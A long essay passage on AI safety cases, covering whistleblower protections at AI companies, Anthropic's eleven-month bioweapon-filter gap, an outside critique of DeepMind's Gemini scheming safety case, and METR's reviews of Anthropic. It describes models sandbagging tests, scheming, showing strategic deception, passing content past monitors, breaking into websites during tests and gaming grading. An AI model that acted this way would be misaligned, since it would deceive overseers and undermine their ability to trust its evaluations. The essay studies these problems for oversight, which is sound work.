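An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose engineers notice a serious fault in one in ten of the evaluations they run, and the company repairs every fault they report. If they report 90 per cent of these faults, about 1 in 90 of the evaluations with no reported fault has a hidden one. If they report only 20 per cent, about 1 in 12 does. Two safety cases that each rely on 20 such evaluations could look identical, but the chance of at least one hidden fault would be 20 per cent at the higher reporting rate and 82 per cent at the lower one, assuming the faults are independent.

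An outside reviewer can question the design of a test, but if someone has altered the log, the reviewer may have no way of knowing that the test differed from its description. Barrett and colleagues point out that without independent verification of the testing equipment, good results may reflect flaws in the equipment rather than the model's real limits. Audits can catch some of these flaws, but the people who ran the tests will often know about them first. A company that punishes honest reports therefore weakens its own evidence, even if its writers believe everything they have written.

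Blame-free reporting cannot reveal faults that nobody has noticed, so the company still needs people who look for them. Blame-free treatment also has to cover weaknesses that authors admit in the safety case itself. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that readers should take some of their human comparison scores "with a pinch of salt" and that some thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary". Barrett and colleagues fairly argue that a more rigorous process would have caught such problems before anyone used the results as evidence of safety. But the reviewers could discuss these weaknesses easily because the researchers had disclosed them, and future authors will have a reason to leave weaknesses out if admitting them brings only criticism.

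## Reporting errors and doubts inside AI companies

Pilots who report their mistakes to NASA know in advance what the regulator will and won't do to them. An engineer who raises a problem at an AI company has less assurance about the consequences. Suppose the engineer who tested the coding agent concludes that the 500 attempts prove very little and tells the manager in charge of the launch, who says it is too late to run more. The law gives that engineer some protection, but it covers fewer people and fewer kinds of doubt than one might expect.

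### What California's law protects

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its whistleblower provisions respond to concerns that employees of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised, according to *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025). The provisions apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

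AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) forbids these companies to retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or to prevent those disclosures through a contract or policy. Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which include death or injury caused by losing control of a model.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. A catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the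 problem.

Applied to the coding agent, and assuming its developer is large enough, the provisions work like this:

| Who reports what, and to whom | Do the provisions apply? |
|---|---|
| The engineer who tests the agent tells a manager that it could evade its checks and shut down hospitals, killing hundreds | Yes, if the engineer has reasonable cause to believe it |
| The same engineer warns the manager of a possible $200 million loss | No, unless the company has also broken the Act |
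| The same engineer tells the outside testing firm about the danger to hospitals | No, because the firm is not among the permitted recipients |
| A product engineer, whose job does not include assessing such risks, tells the Attorney General about a route around the checks | No, though California's general whistleblower law may protect them |

The top claim of the agent's safety case is that no loss will exceed $100 million. An engineer could therefore have proof that this claim is false and still not be covered by the provisions.

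Reporting a breach of the Act is sometimes easier. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to follow their own published safety frameworks. An engineer who knew that a colleague had altered a test log to support a reassuring public report would have good grounds to report it. But the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an engineer who only finds the company's reasoning weak has no breach to report. Many doubts about safety cases are of this kind.

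Employees who qualify are in a strong legal position. They must show that the disclosure probably contributed to their dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Larger developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and share disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, excluding anyone accused in the disclosure concerned. Luskin (2025) criticises the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it with recognising that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights.

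### Europe's attempt to describe a culture

SB 53 mostly covers what happens to the person who speaks up. A company could comply fully, keeping the engineer in the same job at the same salary and sending every monthly update on time, and still launch the agent without anyone answering the objection. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also tries to address this.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that signatories can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 8.3, they promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". The measure lists seven example signs of such a culture, including "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk", giving risk assessors enough independence to be unbiased, and acting appropriately on reports that arrive through internal channels. Another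 is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

The wording on retaliation is broader than California's in one respect, because it covers "any person" who gives the authorities information from work they did for the company, which could include a contractor. The person needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. However, the seven items are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a company could argue that it has a healthy risk culture without ever surveying its staff.

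Surveys can also mislead, because staff who have never objected to anything may sincerely report that they would be comfortable doing so. It would be more informative to ask staff when they last raised a doubt about a safety claim, who replied, and whether anything changed as a result.

The code also has rules on responsibility, which a company can partly satisfy by having an executive who monitors these risks and does not also run research or product development. The coding-agent engineer could then take the objection to someone who would not have to explain a delayed launch.

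The experts who led the drafting thought European law still left gaps in whistleblower protection. They urged the EU's AI Office to open its own reporting channel, where whistleblowers could communicate anonymously and have the same rights as they do when using national channels.

### Company policies and outside grades

AI companies had made their own promises before these rules. In its scaling policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised to let staff anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protect them from retaliation, and create a route to the board for complaints about that officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts not to criticise the company) in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 said that any employee could raise concerns about violations of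 the framework or about how the company was implementing it.

These promises, like SB 53, mainly cover rule-breaking. An employee who thinks the company followed its framework and still reached the wrong answer has a less obvious place to raise that concern.

The most systematic outside comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each a questionnaire, in which 16 of the 34 questions were about whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, each deciding how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

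Whistleblowing falls under "governance and accountability", where it accounts for three of the four indicators: whether the company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and the company's reporting culture and track record. The fourth indicator is company structure, so the grades in this area don't reflect whistleblowing alone. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

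The institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding whether to speak up will probably pay more attention to what happened to the last person who did than to the policy. The institute urged all three Chinese companies in the index to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy.

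Outsiders can grade a published policy fairly well, but they know much less about a company's culture because the cases they hear of are usually ones that went badly. A company with no public disputes may have staff who speak freely or staff who are too frightened to. Companies also wrote their own answers to the questionnaire, and the experts had no interviews like those the expert panel held with Boeing's employees.

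### Eleven months without filters

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a serious error involving its classifiers, automated filters that block a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The company first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where people converse with the models and rate their answers to produce training data. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to figures from the company's risk report given in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

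The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the records that would have alerted reviewers to suspicious exchanges, so nobody could find the problem later without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

Anthropic then used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to review everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk. That judgement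 depends heavily on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts, because staff read only 92.

The company also corrected its previous risk report, from February, which had rated the risk as very low without considering these platforms. It now thinks the rating should have been low. It added that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

This appears to be how specialists in just culture would want a company to explain an error. The account describes a badly designed setting, weak screening by vendors and an incomplete risk assessment, and The Next Web names no employee as the culprit. But The Next Web doesn't report who discovered the gap or whether Anthropic disciplined anyone. The public explanation would look much the same whether someone had been thanked for reporting the setting or an engineer had raised the problem months earlier without getting it fixed.

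Any contractor testing whether the models would give dangerous answers about biology could have seen that nothing blocked them, but might reasonably have assumed that this was intentional. The contractors worked for vendors, and SB 53's new provisions protect only employees. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained unauthorised access to several models, including one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider told Anthropic about it. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, so giving contractors a way to report such problems could be very valuable.

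Disclosure can also help other companies find their errors. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) points out that Anthropic learned its models had broken into real websites during tests only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review old test runs. Anthropic says it reveals its own failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. It has since described a remedy of the sort that a just culture favours, though this follows the break-ins and not the missing filters. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

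A company that discloses its errors can look worse than competitors that publish nothing. The Next Web found no rival that had released anything comparable about its own safeguards. The European code offers some reassurance by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should also make it easier for a company to correct an honest mistake.

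Some of Anthropic's critics have tried not to discourage it from reporting errors. Thezvi found several of the failures in the August report alarming, but thought better of the company for revealing them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes another error, in which the models' written reasoning accidentally affected how the company scored them during training. This could teach a model to hide its intentions. Redwood bluntly criticizes the company's processes, but thanks it for reporting the problem and encourages it to keep doing so.

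None of this shows how safe Anthropic's own staff feel reporting errors and doubts. The company chose what to publish, and admitting a faulty setting may be easier than admitting that a senior manager ignored a warning. US Representative Casar's office wrote to Anthropic about the break-ins and asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the danger. According to the follow-up letter, Anthropic did not fully answer.

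The August report does reveal one internal disagreement. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the report misrepresented or omitted anything. The model's review disclosed that the decision to raise the rating for misalignment risk "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also criticised one section as too reassuring and objected to Anthropic's removal of an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not fully address them before releasing the report.

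A model might be a useful critic because it has no career to protect. But this one was reviewing its own developer's assessment of models like itself, as it acknowledged. It also had access only to what people had written down, so its review would miss any objection that an employee had decided wasn't worth typing.

### Silence without punishment

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

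OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic already had one model, known as Model 2, that it did not plan to release, though Axios had reported in August that the company was not slowing development broadly.

"Many" does not specify how many employees had doubts, and they may have been just as frank with their managers. People who debate such questions with colleagues do not sound terrified. If they did raise their doubts internally, it matters more what changed as a result, which a ban on retaliation would not affect. If they didn't, they may have had reasons other than fear of punishment.

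Competition may be one reason employees keep doubts to themselves. An employee may think a model is unsafe but expect a less careful company to release something similar within months. Objecting then seems to give up the employer's lead without making anyone safer. Employees at the other company can reason the same way, so both groups may stay quiet about risks that both can see. Their employers have encouraged this reasoning. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and that some of them made pausing depend on what competitors do.

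Money can have the same effect without anyone making a threat. Suppose an engineer owns $3 million of the company's shares and expects a six-month launch delay to reduce their value by a fifth. Raising an objection that led to that delay would cost the engineer $600,000. The engineer may never consciously weigh this up, but has a reason to find the evidence for safety a little more convincing than it is. Separating the safety team's bonuses from the launch date would not remove this conflict, because a delay would still reduce the value of the shares.

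In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and said it had never taken away anyone's vested equity.

Resigning is one way to speak more freely. In September 2026, while Anthropic was planning to go public, one of its researchers announced that he was leaving because he thought the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly (WDBO, 2026). A resignation can draw attention to a problem, but the company also loses someone willing to object to its next safety case.

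Ordinary confidentiality agreements are harder to criticise, because AI companies have dangerous secrets. If an employee had told the public about the missing filters before Anthropic fixed them, an attacker could have used the information. But secrecy stops employees from checking whether their doubts are sound. An engineer who suspects that the coding agent realised it was being tested might want to show the records to a university researcher who studies this behaviour, and SB 53 would not protect that conversation. The company could solve much of this problem by allowing staff to speak privately with its outside reviewers, who are already bound to keep its secrets, and by promising in writing not to ask what they discussed.

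An AI company could ask staff for their doubts instead of waiting for them. Before the safety team circulates its conclusion, everyone who worked on the case could privately estimate the chance that the top claim is false, and give a reason. Suppose 24 of 30 people answer below 1 per cent and six answer above 20 per cent, and four of those six worked on the audit of the agent's permissions. An average would hide this pattern, but a chief executive who saw the individual answers would know to look at the audit. The six may have only a vague worry at first, and someone would then have to help them turn it into a specific objection that the company can test.

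## How to challenge a safety case: the outside review of DeepMind's scheming case

Someone with a vague worry about a safety case has to find the step in the argument that the worry affects. Barrett and colleagues did this for the whole of Google DeepMind's published 2025 case, which argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, and they recorded their method.

### The argument under review

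DeepMind considered three ways a scheming model could do severe harm from inside the company: sabotaging code, sabotaging research, and leading people into bad decisions. It argued that the model would need two abilities for any of them. The first was stealth, the ability to get around oversight as well as the most skilled humans could. The second was basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment. DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both.

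Let H mean that the model can cause severe harm by scheming, S that it has enough stealth, and A that it has enough awareness. The argument is then:

1. H requires both S and A.
2. The model lacks S or lacks A.
3. Therefore not H.

The logic is valid, and the second premise is true if the model lacks either stealth or awareness, so it would still hold if DeepMind were wrong about one of them. Suppose DeepMind were 80 per cent sure that the model lacked stealth and 80 per cent sure that it lacked awareness. If those judgements were independent, it could be 96 per cent sure that the model lacked at least one. They may not be independent, because a model that deliberately underperformed could fail both sets of tests. The tests also provide no evidence for the first premise. If DeepMind were only 70 per cent sure of that premise and 96 per cent sure of the second, the argument would support its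 conclusion with about 67 per cent confidence.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers a later model, describes some of the tests. In a stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In an awareness test, a settings file limits the model to writing less at a time than the task requires. The model can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing its own settings.

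### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers each worked about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They first read about safety-case methods. Each then read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts before the group discussed it, so that they wouldn't influence each other's first impressions.

Together, those early notes contained many of the concerns in the final review. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more concerns. At the end of the project, the team went back to the notes and found some good points that nobody had developed. For example, DeepMind had examined whether the model could scheme but not how inclined it was to do so, and had treated the ability as either present or absent.

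The team then checked the scope of the safety case. In its main diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but most of the paper discussed only harm through scheming. The paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold for a single incident: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also mapped the deployed system as eleven components, including its memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve its work. DeepMind's tests had examined only one of these, the language model itself.

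Next, the reviewers worked out their own scenarios for severe harm. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent broad permissions on systems close to live service. The agent proposes a change with a plausible summary, the automated checks pass, and a colleague approves it without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. Under normal load, the new settings cause failures across Google Cloud. The model needs neither stealth nor situational awareness, since it isn't deceiving anyone. DeepMind could fairly reply that this is not scheming, but that would mean its top claim was too broad.

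Experience in aviation suggests that reviewers should spend time on such questions. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that modern aircraft have crashed because their safety requirements were flawed, but none because engineers failed to check a system properly against those requirements. With the 737 MAX, for example, nobody had dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Reviewers who only repeated DeepMind's tests could have missed a similar mistake, though Bloomfield and Rushby add that checking is much harder for machine learning than for conventional software.

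Two reviewers then went through the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and criticising the other's work. Their published list contains 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already raised. Two team members also weighed the evidence by comparing likelihoods, as in the coding-agent example. They reported the results in words, such as "moderate" or "weak", because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They valued the exercise for making them look at the evidence from different angles, but did not find its outputs directly useful.

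### Eleven tests of about three abilities

DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues read the tasks and found that nine tested essentially the same ability: whether the model could notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish the job. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had about three distinct tests.

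To illustrate why this matters with invented numbers, suppose a model that lacks awareness is twice as likely to fail any given test as a model that has it. Eleven independent failures would favour the claim that the model lacks awareness by 2^11, or 2,048 to 1, while three would favour it by only 8 to 1. Someone who began at even odds would end up 99.95 per cent sure of the claim after eleven independent failures and 89 per cent sure after three.

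Repetition still has some value, since a model that fails nine versions of a task probably isn't failing because of a quirk in one. The reviewers accepted the results as moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does not reliably find and remove this kind of obstacle, but they considered the support for DeepMind's broader claim weak. A model might fail because it gives up early or uses tools badly, or it might understand its situation and choose not to act. In real use, it might also learn from its instructions or memory what it failed to discover in a short test.

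The reviewers had similar doubts about the five stealth tests. They thought only two provided meaningful support: one in which the model had to cover its tracks, and one in which it had to get forbidden content past a monitor.

### Accidents as counterexamples

DeepMind justified requiring such a high level of stealth by analogy with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers looked for cases in which people without that skill had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight.

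On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The review puts the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more, although the headline of the article it cites says up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, which cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases a damaging change reached a critical system and the ordinary controls did not stop it, even though nobody had to hide anything.

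Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a counterexample by their definition. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage, but they are still relevant because a saboteur could make the same kind of careless change and call it a mistake. The saboteur would have to know which change would do the damage and get it past the checks, which may be harder than making it by accident. The accidents therefore show that severe harm doesn't always require exceptional stealth, but not how much stealth a saboteur would need.

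The reviewers mention a third case only briefly, though it may be the most relevant. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after a trader concealed unauthorised bets. An employee under oversight had deliberately deceived the bank, and the loss was well above the threshold. DeepMind could answer that the trader was unusually good at concealment, so the reviewers would need more detail about the case to settle the point.

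More generally, the reviewers found that DeepMind had assumed that human oversight of its models would be effective enough without providing evidence for it.

### The search for defeaters

The reviewers took their method from *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020). Robin Bloomfield also co-wrote the review, so he was partly testing his own approach. He and John Rushby compare defeaters to the hazards of a physical system and say engineers should search for them systematically, record them, and deal with each one.

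They distinguish two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to justify the claim, as when nine tests turn out to measure one ability. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, as the CrowdStrike outage was for the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. An author may be able to answer an undercutting defeater by keeping the claim and finding better evidence, but has to change the claim or the system if a rebutting defeater is sound.

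To find undercutting defeaters, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measuring how well evidence separates a claim from its opposite. With e for the evidence and c for the claim, one such measure is:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The measure is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for useless evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the coding agent had a 99 per cent chance of failing all 500 attempts if it couldn't beat the checks, and a 95 per cent chance if it could but was holding back. The measure would be about 0.02. If better tests reduced the second figure to 30 per cent, the same result would score about 0.53. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements to exact numbers here.

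They also want each step of reasoning to be deductive, meaning that the supporting claims guarantee the conclusion. The coding-agent case argues that a harmful action must either get through the checks or go around them. That step is deductive only on the assumption that the agent can do harm only through its own actions on live systems. An agent that gave an engineer dangerously bad advice would not have to pass either check. Under Assurance 2.0, the author has to state that assumption as a separate claim and support it. If the author has no evidence yet, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder claim that something is missing, as a constant reminder.

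The search is complete when nobody can imagine new information that would change the conclusion. This depends on who is looking, and people who built a system may struggle to imagine its failures. Barrett and colleagues therefore tried to prove that the system was unsafe, as Leveson had recommended. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the counter-case to a different team, though they warn that a completely separate argument may produce irrelevant objections.

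In Assurance 2.0, a counter-case argues that the top claim is false. Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases with the easier aim of showing only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. They argued that DeepMind relied too much on its tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model rather than about the company's processes and safety culture. That was enough, because DeepMind had the burden of proof.

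The counter-case about testing contained six arguments, and the reviewers needed only one of them to be strong enough, while DeepMind needed every essential step of its own argument to hold. This makes criticizing a safety case much easier than writing one, and a critic can abuse the advantage by raising many weak objections, hoping that one succeeds. Each objection has to be good enough to damage the case by itself, because six weak objections do not add up to a strong one if they all rest on the same doubt.

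### Assigned critics and sincere ones

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied whether someone told to disagree is as useful as someone who really disagrees. In experiments published in 2001, people considered a personal-injury case and heard a minority view about it, either from someone who appeared to believe it or from someone openly playing devil's advocate.

In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, Nemeth and colleagues found that people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for the view they already held. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who agreed with the assigned position, one who disagreed with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the three, even the advocate who agreed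 with the assigned position. This may be because listeners could dismiss an advocate's arguments as part of the role.

Nemeth measured how people think about a question of judgement and didn't test whether they find faults in an engineering argument. The difference between sincere and assigned critics probably matters less when anyone can check the objection. DeepMind's staff could count how many of the eleven tests involved a configuration file, whatever they thought of the person who raised the objection. Sincerity is likely to matter more for questions such as whether three distinct tests are enough, where a listener has to decide how seriously to take someone's doubt.

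Barrett and colleagues adopted a hostile attitude on purpose, but they also thought the case was incomplete after a first reading. A company choosing someone to write a dissent report could look for a colleague who already has doubts, perhaps using the private estimates described earlier. If nobody has doubts, it should still assign a critic, who can at least search for objections that others can check. The critic could end the report with their own honest estimate of the risk, so that readers can tell the critic's opinion from arguments made for the role.

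### How far the criticism goes

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind beyond an early clarification and DeepMind's chance to comment on a draft near the end. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information instead of reconstructing it. Some of the gaps they found may exist only in the published paper.

Google's documents left the reviewers unsure whether the case had supported the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's documentation cited the case, but Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, described its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", with no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

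The reviewers judged DeepMind's scheming case by the standards they would expect of a case for deployment. For example, they criticised DeepMind for not following a particular notation and for not supplying a hazard log or quantified safety targets. A research paper that proposes a new kind of argument does not normally need these. The reviewers did praise DeepMind for being unusually open about its reasoning.

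One of their standards is out of reach for any developer that relies on testing alone. They say assurance for systems capable of severe harm typically requires failure probabilities of around one in a billion. To show this by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about three billion independent trials without a failure. That is a good reason not to base a high-stakes release on behavioural tests alone, but it doesn't help DeepMind decide which tests to improve.

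The review is also weak evidence for Assurance 2.0, the method it used. The reviewers made many of their findings in the first round of reading, before the structured work began, although they had studied the method the week before. No second team reviewed the same case without the method, so it is unclear how much it added to the judgement of six capable people. The review does show that outsiders can find serious problems using only published material, since the finding about the eleven tests required no access to the model.

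### What Google did next

By November 2025, before the review appeared, Google was using the argument in a report that accompanied the release of Gemini 3 Pro. Google reported that the model solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. Google still called the approach exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

The argument affected how Google interpreted a worrying test result. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe real-world harm because the model's stealth and situational awareness were too weak. The review's stricter standards are easier to justify here than for the original paper, because Google was now relying on the argument to judge the risk from a model it was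 releasing.

The same report addressed one of the defeaters. Google checked its test records for deliberate underperformance and found none, though the model sometimes indicated that its environment was artificial. This is useful evidence, but a model that underperformed without leaving signs in its written reasoning could pass the same check.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised on 17 April, gave stealth and situational awareness a more formal role. Once a model has enough of both that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control, the company must periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside Google. Google may consider the model's inclinations as well as its abilities. It requires a full safety case only at higher thresholds for a model's ability to speed up or automate AI research.

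These changes answer some of the reviewers' concerns, but the review is dated ten days after the new framework. DeepMind may already have seen a draft of the review, or it may have reached the same conclusions independently. Barrett and colleagues do not report any comments from DeepMind.

Later work has examined how Gemini models tend to behave. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found misbehaviour in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulated scenarios, and up to 8 per cent under more adversarial testing. Models that recognised a test usually behaved more safely, so the rate in real use could be higher. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's newer model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. Such results can support a claim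 that a model is unlikely to scheme, whereas DeepMind originally claimed that a model couldn't succeed if it tried.

### Four ways to answer a defeater

An author who receives a sound defeater can fix the system, narrow the claim, add evidence, or accept the doubt openly. The table shows how each response applies to DeepMind's case and to the coding agent.

| Response | DeepMind's case | The coding agent |
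|---|---|---|
| Fix the system | Remove access that would give the model information it could not find for itself | Make a second engineer approve any risky step that the agent recommends |
| Narrow the claim | Say that the case covers only scheming, by one version of the model, in a defined setting | Claim safety only for work on internal code, and block access to live systems |
| Add evidence | Test the whole deployed system, including its memory, over several sessions | Run tests that the agent cannot easily distinguish from real work |
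| Accept the doubt openly | Estimate the risk that the model underperformed on purpose, and explain why it is acceptable | Tell the chief executive that the agent may have held back, and record the decision |

Fixing the system is the most direct response because it can reduce the danger itself. But the company ran its tests before the fix, so the author has to check whether the results still apply. Narrowing the claim is honest only if the company restricts the system to match. If the author removes live systems from the claim but the coding agent can still access them, the danger remains and nobody has argued that it is acceptable.

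New evidence helps resolve a doubt only if it would probably look different were the doubt justified. A tenth test involving a configuration file would have added little to DeepMind's nine. Accepting a doubt requires more than listing it. DeepMind deserves credit for disclosing 10 of the 20 defeaters, but Barrett and colleagues found that it neither estimated the risks they posed nor explained why those risks were acceptable. Whoever is responsible for the release should decide whether to accept a doubt, because an author who could do so without anyone else's approval would have an easy way to finish the case.

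If an investigation shows that a defeater is mistaken, *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for dismissing it so that reviewers can check them. If the investigation is inconclusive, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) would leave the affected claim marked as unsupported, so that the safety case's author can't treat a lack of proof as an answer to the defeater.

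Authors can also abuse the process by filling a case with weak objections and refuting them all. *Defeater Cards* calls these "confidence-inflating" defeaters. A safety case with 50 answered objections may look thoroughly tested even if the objections are weak, so the count means little until someone has read them. The same is true of DeepMind's count of eleven tests.

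## What reviewers need from the developer: METR's reviews of Anthropic

Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's scheming case from a published paper, with very little help from its authors. They could count the tests but not check that DeepMind had run them as described, and DeepMind was not obliged to respond to the reviewers. METR, the evaluation organisation, has had better conditions at Anthropic. It published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and November 2026, and its access and rights to publish varied between reviews.

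### What separates review from commentary

To review a safety case properly, a person needs the evidence behind the argument, the skill to interpret it, and enough time to finish before the decision. They also need the freedom to publish an unwelcome conclusion, and an author who has to respond to it by changing the case or explaining why they won't.

The coding agent example shows what happens when one of these is missing. A testing firm that sees only a summary of the 500 attempts cannot discover that the settings limited the agent to 20 actions. A firm that sees the settings but has never tested an agent may not realise that the limit matters. If the firm reports a month after the launch, the agent has already had its access for a month. If a contract forbids the firm from publishing, customers never learn of the problem. If nobody has to reply, the chief executive can read the objection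 and launch anyway.

Internal reviewers know the company's systems and can usually see what they need, but they work for the people whose argument they are criticising. External reviewers are more independent but have to negotiate for information and access.

Reviewers can check the developer's argument, as Barrett and colleagues did, or run their own tests, as METR did on the agents of four companies. Someone who only checks the argument may find a missing step or an overly broad claim but has to trust the data. New tests can show that the data are wrong but may not reveal that everyone is testing for the wrong danger. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR mostly checks arguments and adds some of its own measurements as a second opinion.

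### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic's pilot report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in unusual detail. The review began on 20 August, when Anthropic shared a draft, and ended with publication on 28 October. METR saw the unredacted report, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and a draft review by a team at Anthropic that stress-tests such arguments.

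METR then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. These included that Anthropic knew of no special reason to think the model's test results were misleading, and that METR's access was good enough to draw out roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. It also asked to interview employees who had not read them, to compare what they believed with what the company had stated. METR managed only one interview before publication, and found no substantial inconsistency.

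The checklist led to a correction. METR asked how much Anthropic's training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which can make the reasoning less reliable as evidence. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of its report. Barrett and colleagues could not have prompted a correction like this, because it depended on facts that only the developer had. Even METR had to take Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind each model largely on trust.

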